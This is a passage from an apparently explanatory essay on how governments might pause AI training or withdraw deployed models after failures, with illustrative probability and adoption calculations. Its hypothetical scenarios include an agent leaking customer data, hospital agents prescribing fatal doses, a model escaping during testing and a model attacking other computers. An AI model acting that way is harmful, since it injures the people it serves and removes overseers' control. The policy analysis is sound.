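| A shop's agent leaks customers' data | The shop withdraws it | It can use another product or its staff |
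| Hospital agents prescribe fatal doses | Hospitals restore human approval | Doctors can still check prescriptions |
| A model escapes during testing and kills nobody | Its developer pauses | The developer can identify and repair the weakness |
| Several companies' models cause deaths in the same way | A national moratorium on that use or on new training | Switching suppliers wouldn't remove the danger |
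| Such failures kill people in several countries, and governments agree on the cause | An international ban on some kinds of training or use | Each government fears other countries' models as well as its own |

A second failure at a different company could matter much more than the first. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that all advanced models share a dangerous flaw. If they do, the chance that another company's model fails in the same way within a year is 50%. If they don't, it is 2%. After a second company's model fails, the chance that the flaw is shared is

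(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 74%

These numbers are made up, but they show how two similar failures could turn a case for pausing one company into a case for stopping all of them. Companies would therefore have a reason to argue that their rivals' accidents were different.

A national moratorium would probably be narrow and short at first. The 2010 US moratorium on deepwater drilling left existing wells in production and ended within five months. A government could similarly stop the largest training runs for a few months and let businesses keep using the models they have. An international ban is much less likely, because a disaster would have to convince rival governments that continuing was more dangerous than falling behind.

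### Halting development and removing AI already in use

AI use can grow even while development is halted, because firms can keep using existing models and others can adopt them. Suppose 20% of firms use AI, and each year 10% of non-users adopt it and 5% of users give it up. If the government bans all new training for a year and those rates don't change, use still rises to 27%.

Removing AI already in use is harder than delaying a new model because it disrupts customers immediately. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that shutdown orders raise concerns about whether businesses that rely on the models could keep operating. A hospital that uses a model to schedule its operations may struggle to go even a week without it, though it can wait a year for a better one.

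Officials also can't remove every copy of an AI model. A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded. An order to the developer would therefore work better for large companies' closed models than for open models already running on thousands of machines.

The right kind of halt depends on whether the danger comes from models already in use or from those still being developed. Stopping the training of a new model won't help if its predecessor is attacking other computers, and withdrawing a customer service agent won't help if developers can't control the next generation of models. After a disaster, officials may prefer to stop training because few voters would notice, even when the dangerous system is already in use.
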